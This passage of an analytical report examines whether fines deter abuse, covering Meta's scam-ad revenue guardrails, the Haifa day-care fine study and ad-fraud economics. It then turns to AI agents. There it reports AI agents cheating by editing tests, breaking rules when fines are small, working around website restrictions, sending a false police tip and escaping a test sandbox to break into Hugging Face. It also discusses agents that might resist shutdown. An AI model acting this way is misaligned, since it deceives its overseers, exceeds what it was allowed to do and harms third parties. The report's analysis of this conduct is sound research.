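Meta also tolerated repeated offences. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. A large advertiser will collect more false alarms. If it runs 100,000 ads and Meta wrongly flags 0.5% of them, it gets 500 strikes. But Meta could allow for this by limiting the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules, which would give big spenders less room for fraud.

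In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from costing it more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, so the team could have removed less than 4% of that revenue. The limit also included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

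Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. In November 2024, its staff noted that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. They also wrote that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, but Stone denied that this was the company's policy. A $1 billion fine would be about 14% of one year's revenue from these ads, or a smaller share if it covered several years, and an operator who expected to lose only that much would continue.

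Taiwanese regulators threatened Meta with a much larger penalty of $180,000 for every scam ad it ran from an unverified advertiser. Ads that broke Meta's rules were bringing in about $342 million a year there, equal to about 1,900 such fines. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify advertisers.

Taiwan's digital ministry says stricter regulation cut investment scam ads by 96%. Verification probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the ministry also built its own system for scanning ads and a portal for reporting them. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, as one would expect if the threat of fines worked. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries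 instead, so some of the harm moved abroad.

Lawsuits could make scam ads more expensive for Meta elsewhere. The Next Web (2026) reports that the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, alleging that it "charged fraudsters extra for the right to advertise scams". Wagner (2026) reports that Santa Clara County sued in May 2026. The county's complaint relies heavily on the Reuters articles, so it adds little independent evidence about penalty bids or the guardrail. If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs may obtain the documents themselves.

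### The China episode

Meta for a time enforced its rules more strictly against Chinese advertisers. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people in other countries. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which recruit smaller ones. Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from these ads came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

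A special enforcement team cut banned ads' share of Meta's Chinese revenue to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then told the team to pause its work, disbanded it and lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%.

Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered it disbanded but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also said Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because the new agencies had behaved so badly. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, reports that Meta had reinstated 4,000 agencies that brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke the rules. Those ads therefore brought in about $120 million, while a rise from 9% to 16% of $18 billion is about $1.3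 billion. Unless the reinstated agencies grew very quickly, most of the increase came from agencies Meta was already working with. The end of the special team's work therefore seems a likelier cause than the brief end of the freeze, although scammers may also have adapted.

Meta sometimes used penalty bids where a ban would have been easy to justify. More than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more for ads and says it later cut ties. Reuters visited the area of the company's listed headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

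In early 2025 Meta also began cutting the commissions, normally about 10%, of agencies that brought in too many bad ads. Suppose an agency places $1 million of ads, of which $100,000 are banned. The agency earns $100,000 in commission, or $90,000 if it turns the banned ads away. To make turning them away worthwhile, Meta would have to cut the agency's rate on all its ads below 9%, or below 5% if half the ads were banned. Agencies can also charge scammers extra. When Horwitz told three small agencies that his test ads would break Meta's rules, they accepted him for a slightly higher commission.

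The cuts don't seem to have changed many agencies' behaviour. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, mostly under special protections for agency partners. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that a platform could simply drop partners whose violation rates stay above a threshold.

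### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks they only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child at six randomly chosen centres for parents more than ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of week 17 and kept counting for four more weeks.

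| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled at the centres with the fine, and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data are not enough to choose between them. The first is that before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would expel the child. Parents took the fine to mean that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after it ended. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, and now they felt they were buying a service. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so 10 shekels was a reasonable price for half an hour.

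The result may not generalise well. In an online survey about a similar situation, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*) found that a fine reduced how late people expected to be, and did not find the predicted change in moral attitudes. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the original study had only ten centres. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

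The change in social norms is mainly a risk with otherwise honest people, such as a musician who feels guilty about buying plays until a €10 charge makes it seem like an ordinary expense. But the first explanation can apply even to bot operators, since one who expected a ban and received a small fine learns that the platform is more lenient than it seemed.

A platform's fine works like a price if the abuser can pay it, carry on and still profit. A price makes sense when an activity is sometimes worth the trouble it causes, as picking up a child late may be for a parent stuck at work, but fake plays and scam ads have no such value. A platform can make its fine look less like a price by stating in the first notice how many further offences will lead to removal, and then applying that limit however much the account spends.

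Penalty bids are unusual because the advertiser may never know about them. A scammer who loses an auction sees only that the ad did not run. The penalty can still make scams less profitable, but it doesn't warn the advertiser or show that Meta has chosen not to ban them.

### Why an ad network might fight fraud anyway

Several economic models conclude that ad networks gain by fighting fraud, even though they earn a commission on fake clicks. Mungamuru and Weis (2008) found in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* that networks have an incentive to combat it aggressively. In a talk on the model, Weis, who worked at Google, said better filtering gives a network a competitive advantage.

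The argument depends on advertisers adjusting their bids to the quality of the clicks. Suppose a network delivers 1,000 real clicks worth $1 each and 250 fake ones. If it charges for all 1,250, advertisers who know the overall quality will pay 80 cents a click, or $1,000 in total. If it removes the fakes, they will pay $1 for each real click, again $1,000 in total. With a 30% commission, the network earns $300 either way. But honest publishers receive $700 if the network removes the fakes and $560 if it doesn't, so they have a reason to switch to a network with a better filter.

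If advertisers don't notice the fakes, they pay $1,250 and the network earns $375. The network earns the extra $75 by ignoring the fakes, but only until advertisers find out.

In *A Game of Clicks*, Dritsoula and Musacchio point out that the earlier analysis considers only a network's best immediate response, not the equilibrium between competing networks. In their own model, two networks compete for publishers by choosing how strictly to filter and how much revenue to share, and both end up filtering as strictly as possible. Taken literally, this means they would reject nearly every click, including real ones, because advertisers would pay enough for the few that remained to offset the lost volume. The model is useful for showing the direction of the incentive, but it clearly leaves out much of the cost of false positives.

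*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* includes that cost. In this model by Chen, Kumar and Ray, the network first sets its detection rate and payment per click. Publishers then decide whether to join, and dishonest ones decide how many clicks to fake. Finally, advertisers lower what they will pay according to the share of charged clicks that are fake. Stricter detection also catches honest publishers, so the network may have to pay publishers more to keep them.

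Removing dishonest publishers can backfire in this model. If the network pays P per click, catches a share s of the fakes and charges a penalty of w times P on those, a fake click earns on average

P[1 − s(1 + w)]

The formula for a fake click's expected earnings has the same form as the earlier one for Apple's surcharge. Suppose the network pays 60 cents per click, catches 80% of fake clicks and charges a penalty of 5% of the payment on each one it catches. A fake click then earns 9.6 cents on average. Now suppose the network bans half the dishonest publishers and, believing the problem is smaller, relaxes detection to 50% and raises the payment to 80 cents. A fake click now earns 38 cents. In the model, each dishonest publisher's fake clicks rise in proportion to these earnings, so the remaining half would each fake about four times as many clicks, and total fraud would roughly double.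 These numbers are only illustrative, but Chen said in George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026) that relaxed detection could encourage the remaining publishers to commit "much more fraud". A network could avoid this by keeping detection strict after the bans.

These models probably describe click fraud better than Meta's scam ads. Advertisers who pay for fake clicks can notice disappointing sales and bid less. The victims of scam ads are Facebook and Instagram users, who pay Meta nothing and so can't respond by paying less. Leathern argues that scams eventually make people distrust all advertising, which would hurt honest advertisers and therefore Meta. This does put pressure on Meta, but slowly, and Meta shares that pressure with every other platform that runs scam ads.

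Even for click fraud, a platform's incentive to stop the abuse depends on how much advertisers know about it. Chen advises advertisers to check the network's reports with independent tools. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that no platform publishes how common scams are, so advertisers and users who would prefer a cleaner platform can't easily find one.

### Who should keep the money

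Letting the platform keep the fines it collects can affect how large it sets them. Suppose 1,000 people would each make one abusive attempt if there were no fine, and each extra dollar of fine discourages 50 of them. Suppose also that the platform catches everyone else and they all pay. A $20 fine would end the abuse but bring in nothing. A platform that keeps the money, and otherwise neither gains nor loses from the abuse, would make the most from a $10 fine, which leaves 500 attempts and brings in $5,000.

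The table shows which fine would be most profitable if each attempt also cost the platform something or earned it something.

| Effect of each attempt on the platform, before the fine | Best fine if the platform keeps all the money | Best fine if it keeps a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Costs it $4 | $12 (400 attempts remain) | $18 (100 remain) |
| No effect | $10 (500 remain) | $10 (500 remain) |
| Earns it $2 | $9 (550 remain) | $6 (700 remain) |

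Giving away most of the fine revenue improves deterrence if the platform loses from the abuse, because the fines then compensate the platform for less of the damage. If the platform profits from the abuse, giving the revenue away weakens deterrence, since a higher fine drives away business and brings in little in return. Requiring Meta to give its penalty-bid revenue to charity could therefore lead it to lower the penalties, unless somebody else set them.

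When Apple puts penalties into the royalty pool, or an ad network refunds its advertisers, the money goes to the people who lost it. Meta would find it harder to compensate victims of scam ads, who usually send their money directly to the scammer. The victims would have to file claims, and somebody would have to check them.

A state that fines the platform can set the penalty without worrying about ad sales, as Taiwan did. But the money does not automatically reach the victims. Santa Clara County is asking for restitution as well as civil penalties, and for an order to stop the alleged practices.

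Making platforms liable for their users' losses would compensate those users and deter platforms much more strongly than the fines Meta expected. Meta calculated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. It estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, or up to roughly $9.9 billion in total at its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Liability in those two markets alone could cost Meta nearly as much as verifying advertisers everywhere.

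## Whether AI agents respond to sanctions and who answers for them

A fine on Meta can work because the people who run the company want to keep its money. An autonomous AI agent, which plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one, may not be deterred by the threat of losing anything. It can also commit abuse that nobody ordered. The effect of a sanction then depends a good deal on who is behind the agent.

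### Whom a fine or ban reaches

A fraudster can give an agent the work that Smith did himself, such as finding tracks, opening accounts and keeping the bots running. A fine or ban falls on the fraudster, if the platform can collect the money or keep the fraudster out. The agent's reaction matters less, because the fraudster can try another AI model if one refuses the job. An agent told to maximise profit may fit Becker's model better than a person does, since it can recalculate the expected profit each time the platform catches a track.

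An agent can also commit abuse while pursuing a lawful owner's goal. Suppose a developer gives an agent $500 to raise an app's rank, and the agent spends it on fake installs. The developer would pay any fine, and could lose the $72,000 in the earlier example if banned. That gives the developer a strong reason to prevent a repeat, but the agent loses nothing unless the developer changes or replaces it.

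In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune, one Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. If the site had blocked the sender, it would have been blocking Anthropic. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension limited what Claude could do next but didn't give it a penalty to weigh beforehand.

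Finally, an agent's owner may be impossible to find because they have died, disappeared or hidden, which leaves nobody to change the agent's instructions. A fine can then take only money that the platform holds or a court can seize, and a ban can block only the account.

### The agent that received 54 sanctions

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports the most direct test of sanctions on AI agents, a simulated town of ten agents. Each agent had its own profile, but all used the same version of Grok, xAI's language model. The researchers chose Grok because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier simulation by another company. The agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Most of these crimes raised an agent's "Influence", a score that set its pay for work. Victims and witnesses could report a crime,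 and the offender was penalized as soon as a report was proven.

The researchers compared two kinds of enforcement, with five runs of two simulated days each. In one, a genuine report succeeded with a probability taken from Australian crime statistics. In the other, a signed record of every action proved every genuine report. The agents committed 154 crimes under the weaker system and 118 under the stronger one. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn.

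The agent Anchor's profile included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and in its written reasoning the agent treated being reported as more conflict. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that a sanction may not change an agent's behaviour if it leaves the agent's instructions unchanged. That explanation is convincing for Anchor, but an agent that fakes plays has been told to make money, and a fine reduces the money it makes.

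Crime also gained agents more points on average than it lost them in the simulation. By the researchers' rough calculation, an intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report deducted 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even with certain proof, and about 34 without it. Intimidation would have stopped being worthwhile only if agents had reported more than 38% of cases and proof had been certain. An agent concerned only with its score should therefore also have kept intimidating others. The experiment shows that Anchor ignored penalties too small to outweigh the gains, which is weaker evidence than the count of 54 suggests.

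The other nine agents look more deterrable. They committed 28 crimes under the weaker system and 11 under the stronger one. An earlier study in the same town also included runs without enforcement:

| Crimes in five runs | No enforcement | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 |
| The other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 |

Victims filed few reports in that study, so the nine had seen little punishment and were probably reacting to their instructions, which in the last column stated that "a reported crime is always proven". But the number of crimes varied widely between runs with identical rules, and five runs is a small sample.

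Another study suggests that agents can be slow to learn how enforcement really works. The researchers let one organisation run the town's justice system dishonestly. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports against other organisations' agents and none of the 42 complaints that agents filed. Complaints from the victims' organisations rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, whereas a person would soon have stopped complaining.

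A rule that blocked the criminal actions before they took effect did stop Anchor, and by design it reduced crime to zero. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind that rule, so they have an interest in the comparison, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run. The closest equivalent for a streaming service is to detect fake plays before paying for them.

### Telling an agent about a fine

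Other experiments vary the threat of punishment. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental law required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the law saved $2,400. Some versions of the instructions mentioned a fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, $4,800 with a "possible" one or $7,200 with a "likely" one.

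When the instructions stated the requirement but no fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Adding the small, unlikely fine cut its compliance to 34%, and the large, likely fine restored it to 100%. Compliance by Gemma 4, another Google model, fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100%.

Gemini's behaviour makes financial sense. A $2,400 fine only cancels the saving, so breaking the law pays unless an audit is certain. A $7,200 fine makes it unprofitable once the chance of an audit exceeds one in three. Like the parents in Haifa, some models seem to treat a small fine as a price. Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving the amount out of such models' instructions, but an agent with internet access can look up Spotify's €10 fee. It would be safer to set the penalty high enough to make violations unprofitable.

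The experiment raised the size of the fine and the chance of an audit together, so it cannot separate their effects. Each combination had only 25 trials, so each result is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. The company, not the agent, would have paid the fine, so the results show how the models responded to a penalty on their owner. That makes them most relevant to lawful businesses whose agents might cut corners.

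News of enforcement affected some models more than the threat alone. With a neutrally worded law and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% with news that another company had been fined. Pressure from the owner's side could reverse such gains. No model complied more than 9% of the time under the same weak enforcement when an employee pleaded an urgent deadline.

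In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) varied the chance that cheating would be noticed without mentioning a penalty. They gave models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so a program could pass every test only by breaking the specification. Half the time, they added a notice that a human auditor would review every change. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model cheated, by editing the test or by writing a program to satisfy it.

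| Model | No notice | Auditor notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (Alibaba) | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 100% | 100% |

The notice had no statistically significant effect in Ozer and Nti's preregistered test, which excluded Kimi and Gemini. The drops for GPT and Kimi come from exploratory analysis. If those drops are real, the same warning deters some models but not others, and a platform usually cannot tell which model it is dealing with.

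Asking the model about its behavior would not help much. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but cheated in 86% of the programming attempts. Telling the models that the specification took priority over the test, and that they could report the conflict, worked far better than threatening an audit. With that instruction, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

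Wang and colleagues' *Law in Silico* (2025) found a more orderly response to punishment. Simulated crime rates rose sharply when the researchers told the agents that people rarely got into trouble, and fell to zero in three scenarios when serious consequences were likely. But the models were simulating citizens of a particular country, so they may have been predicting how people would react to punishment rather than reacting to it themselves.

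In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested escalating fines followed by suspension, a system much like a platform's. Eighteen agents using the DeepSeek-V3 model traded goods for 200 rounds and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. An automatic regulator warned persistent cheats, then fined them 2, 4 and 6 points, then suspended them for three rounds. During the experiment, the researchers added 16 traders programmed to always cheat.

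| Design | Average honest trader's total score |
|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees exchanges | 1,556 |
| Escalating fines, then suspension | 1,288 |
| No enforcement | 1,209 |
| Traders pay to punish each other | 685 |

The design with fines and suspensions scored about 7% higher than the one with no enforcement, but each was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The two designs scored the same in the first 50 rounds, before the programmed cheats arrived. Those cheats could not respond to a fine, so any later advantage probably came from suspending them, which is incapacitation rather than deterrence.

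### Agents that learn from penalties

The language models in these experiments read about penalties but were not retrained on the results, whereas other agents learn from every payment. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) simulates two competing platforms whose software sets prices by Q-learning, which estimates how profitable each price will be and revises the estimate after each round. Over 500 million rounds, the two programs learned to keep prices high without communicating.

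Chica and colleagues then subtracted a penalty inside the learning rule:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + expected future profit − ρ × excess price)

Here ρ is the size of the penalty, and the excess is how far a platform's price exceeds the average of the two prices. On a scale where 0 is normal competition and 1 is full collusion, the programs scored above 0.7 without a penalty in two markets where users gained a lot from each other's presence. The score fell steeply as ρ rose, reaching 0.3 when ρ was 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in the other. That is about the level in a market without those benefits.

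A penalty can change what a learning agent does even if the agent fears nothing. But this penalty was certain, immediate and impossible to avoid by changing names, because the researchers wrote it into the program. It also applied only to the more expensive platform, so two platforms colluding on the same inflated price would have paid nothing. The penalty probably worked because whichever program raised its price first had to pay.

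If a fraudster trains an agent on actual earnings, a streaming service can influence what the agent learns by withholding money from the fraudster's tracks. The agent may learn to stop targeting the service or to disguise its plays better, and the penalty encourages both equally.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews this experiment alongside other possible sanctions, such as taking away an agent's tools or excluding it from a market. It warns that a developer could alter a sanctioned model by 1% and relaunch it with a clean record. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. Platforms therefore have good reason to attach penalties to the person who receives the money rather than to the software.

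### Can an agent itself be held to account?

Some legal scholars nevertheless want to sanction agents directly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that agents make decisions no human reviews and pursue goals that may differ from their owners'. Almost any goal requires money and computing power. A competent agent will therefore obey a rule when the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it, whether or not the agent is conscious.

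To work as a deterrent, a penalty has to reach the right agent, which is difficult when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an agent with stable goals of its own. They propose to provide both through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate.

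The AI managers would control the A-corp's money, so they would have a reason to share authority only with agents that had the same goals. If they were careless, another agent might waste the money or incur a fine. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go broke, leaving those that behave like coherent organisations and respond to the law as companies do.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, doubts that penalties can deter agents as they deter people. A scientist who disables a safety check knows that it may damage their career. An agent may predict the same consequences, but it has no career, and most current systems have no lasting interest in their own future. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the agent.

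DeBardeleben's main example is an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days, looking for solutions to a benchmark. DeBardeleben thinks that calling the agent "rogue" assigns responsibility wrongly, because it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it.

Developers could try to build agents that care about their own survival or reputation, and penalties might then affect them. DeBardeleben warns that such agents might also resist being shut down, or hide defects to keep their authority. A safer approach is to make sure the process proposing an action is not the only one approving and auditing it.

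The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Arbel and colleagues' argument requires only that an agent need money for something, not that it fear punishment. Anchor did not need its score in order to start a fight, but an agent told to earn royalties needs them to succeed. However, an agent that guards its money to pursue its goals has a reason to hide it from courts and platforms, which is close to the danger DeBardeleben describes. None of the experiments can settle this, because none let an agent keep its earnings and memory for months while facing penalties large enough to make abuse unprofitable.

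### Making agents put up money

An A-corp with no money would be as judgment-proof as a person with no money, and its owners might register another. A platform could therefore require an agent to place money in escrow with a third party until its work passes inspection. This resembles a deposit from a human account holder, but an agent can make thousands of copies of itself, so each copy would need its own stake.

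The fake track in the earlier example costs $2, earns $10 if nobody notices and has a 40% chance of being caught. If an agent puts up a single $10 stake and 100 copies of the agent each release a track, they can expect to collect $600, spend $200 and lose the stake once, for a profit of $390. If every track needs its own $10 stake, they can expect to lose 40 stakes, or $400, and break even.

An honest agent with 100 tracks would have to lock up $1,000, which costs about $10 a month at 1% monthly interest. That is a lot for music that earns pennies, so a service might ask for stakes only from accounts that release music unusually fast.

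Escrow also doesn't depend on the agent's psychology. Even if the agent ignores the risk, the stake compensates the people the agent harmed, and whoever supplied the money has a reason to find out what happened. Ng and Shen's mediator succeeded for a similar reason. It guaranteed both sides of an exchange, so there was nothing to punish afterwards.

### Agents that pay their own way

Escrow could matter most for agents without owners. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that earn enough to buy their own computing power and keep running without a human sponsor. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its running costs. It becomes hard to shut down when it can start new copies faster than others can remove them.

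Qu and colleagues regard such agents as a near-term possibility and describe mostly early signs, such as an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a benchmark in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but that result predates the current models, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that keeps paying for its server years after its owner has died. If the agent causes harm, there is no responsible person to find. The paper compares the agent to a ship with a distant or hidden owner. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim, and the paper suggests that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

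Comparing an agent to a ship is useful but overstates the court's power. Unlike a ship, an agent may have copies elsewhere and keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody else can open. But an agent has to rent computers, much as a ship has to come into port, so a court could order the hosting company to cut it off. The agent might then move to a company in another country.

A platform that pays an agent can also sanction it by withholding payment. Suppose an agent costs $100 a month to run and earns $30 a month from fake plays on each of five accounts. If the platform detects the fake plays behind 40% of that $150 and withholds the money, the agent receives $90 and loses $10 a month. Without an owner to add funds, it stops when its savings run out, unless it finds other work. For an ownerless agent that depends on fake plays, demonetisation can eventually have the same effect as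 a ban. An additional fine would speed this up only if the agent had money the platform could collect.

The claim that self-funding agents escape liability also depends on nobody profiting from them. Qu and colleagues expect the first ones to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of the surplus, because that gives someone a reason to build them. As long as those payments continue, investigators have a person to look for, even if cryptocurrency complicates the search. The case is harder when somebody releases an agent as an experiment and never profits from it.

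### The law on owners and developers

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, people sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The developer whose agent bought fake installs could not escape a civil claim just by blaming the agent. But the law does not make anyone automatically liable. The claimant still has to find a defendant and prove the case, and the defendant can still argue, for example, that the harm was unforeseeable.

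Criminal law is harder to apply to a lawful owner. The kind of fraud Smith admitted requires intent to defraud, which an owner who did not know about the fake installs would lack. A platform's contract, however, can make the account holder responsible for anything software does through the account.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As of 4 December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. On that description, it would mainly cover agents that commit abuse while working for lawful owners, because abuse ordered by a fraudster is hardly unintended. If an agent has no reachable owner, though, victims might still be able to sue the model's developer.

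There is a good case for making owners pay for ordinary abuse, because they choose the model and write its instructions. In the purchasing experiment, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Suppose a firm's agent places 100 promotions a month, 5% of them abusive, and the platform catches 40% of the abusive ones and charges $50 for each. The firm expects to pay $100 a month. Switching to a model that produces only 1% abusive promotions would cut this to $20, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $80 a month more for that model. The fine can therefore reduce abuse by changing which model the firm uses, even if it has no effect on how either model behaves.

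Owners can do much less about faults they have no practical way to discover. A small firm that tested GPT-5.6 Sol with hypothetical questions would have found nothing wrong, because the problem appeared only in the programming tasks. OpenAI can run such tasks as tests far more cheaply than each customer can, which is an argument for making the developer bear part of the loss when a model behaves much worse at work than in conversation.

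## What changes when an attempt costs almost nothing

A firm whose agent misbehaves can switch to a better model, but an operator intent on abuse can use a cheap one to make thousands of attempts. Several companies now publish figures that roughly indicate the scale.

### Volumes in 2026

Deezer, a French streaming service, has tracked AI-made music since January 2025 with software that detects the traces music generators leave in recordings. Its report *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives a figure of about 90,000 such tracks a day in June, more than half of all new music on the busiest days. *Apple Music Has Flagged 2B Fraudulent Streams. Here's What I Actually See* (Pye) puts the number at 60,000 around January. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) still puts it at nearly 90,000 in October, so the growth may have paused.

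Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays on AI-made tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. But AI-made tracks get only 1% to 3% of all plays, so fake plays on them make up at most about 2.6% of the total, or roughly a third of the fraud Deezer found. Most of the fake plays were therefore on other music, perhaps partly because bot operators play genuine songs alongside their own.

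Apple says AI development tools are also driving "a surge in app submissions". *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that 235,800 new apps reached the App Store in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) puts the total for January to June at almost 560,000, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter. These figures don't measure abuse. Many of the apps come from people with little coding experience, and downloads have risen only 2% this year, so most of the new developers are probably honest and earn very little.

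It is hard to tell how much of the new traffic in advertising is abusive. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in 2025, starting from almost nothing. By December, agents produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Most AI-driven traffic came from programs collecting web pages. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), the company's chief executive gave a similar figure, about 2%, but described it as a share of all the traffic the company observes, which would be a much larger amount. The report's definition seems safer to use.

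DoubleVerify, which sells fraud detection to advertisers, found that AI bots accounted for up to 15% of ad clicks in campaigns without its protection. It adds that these bots aren't necessarily fraudulent. A shopping assistant that clicks an ad while comparing prices wastes the advertiser's money, but its purpose isn't to earn a publisher 70 cents.

### Which costs have fallen

Making content has become much cheaper. Under Smith's contract, the minimum price of an AI-made song worked out at between 20 cents and $2. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) gives a more recent price from a network of more than 200 websites built to collect ad money. The network's owners left their software exposed, which revealed that each slide of an article cost them 4 cents. An article could have 56 slides with eight ads on each, so an article with 448 ad slots cost $2.24.

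Such a page needs very few readers to cover its cost. Recorded Future (2023) cites ad revenue of 0.08 to 2 cents per view, so even at the lowest rate, seven readers who clicked through all 56 slides would be enough. Bots will click through every slide, though few people would.

Accounts are cheap too, at around 10 cents on many platforms that check only a phone number. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports that prices rise before national elections, so buyers can't get unlimited accounts at the usual price. AI agents can also do some of the work of running accounts, while Smith paid people to open his.

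Verified identities and payout accounts don't seem to have become cheaper in the same way, though the best evidence is indirect. HUMAN Security tracks prices for stolen accounts on one criminal marketplace. Accounts at one cryptocurrency exchange, which are useful for moving money, rose from under $500 to as much as $4,500 in a year. The increase suggests that these accounts have become harder to steal, although buyers may also be paying for the money inside. Stolen accounts at one hotel chain fell from $201 to $40.50 over the same period, so security has not improved everywhere.

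Each fake play still costs something in computing and subscriptions. At Smith's ratio of costs to royalties, an operator spends about 6.5 cents to earn 50 cents, even if the song itself costs nothing. A tenth of a cent per attempt is more realistic for something like fake reviews, where an operator can use a 10-cent account a hundred times.

### One example for every design

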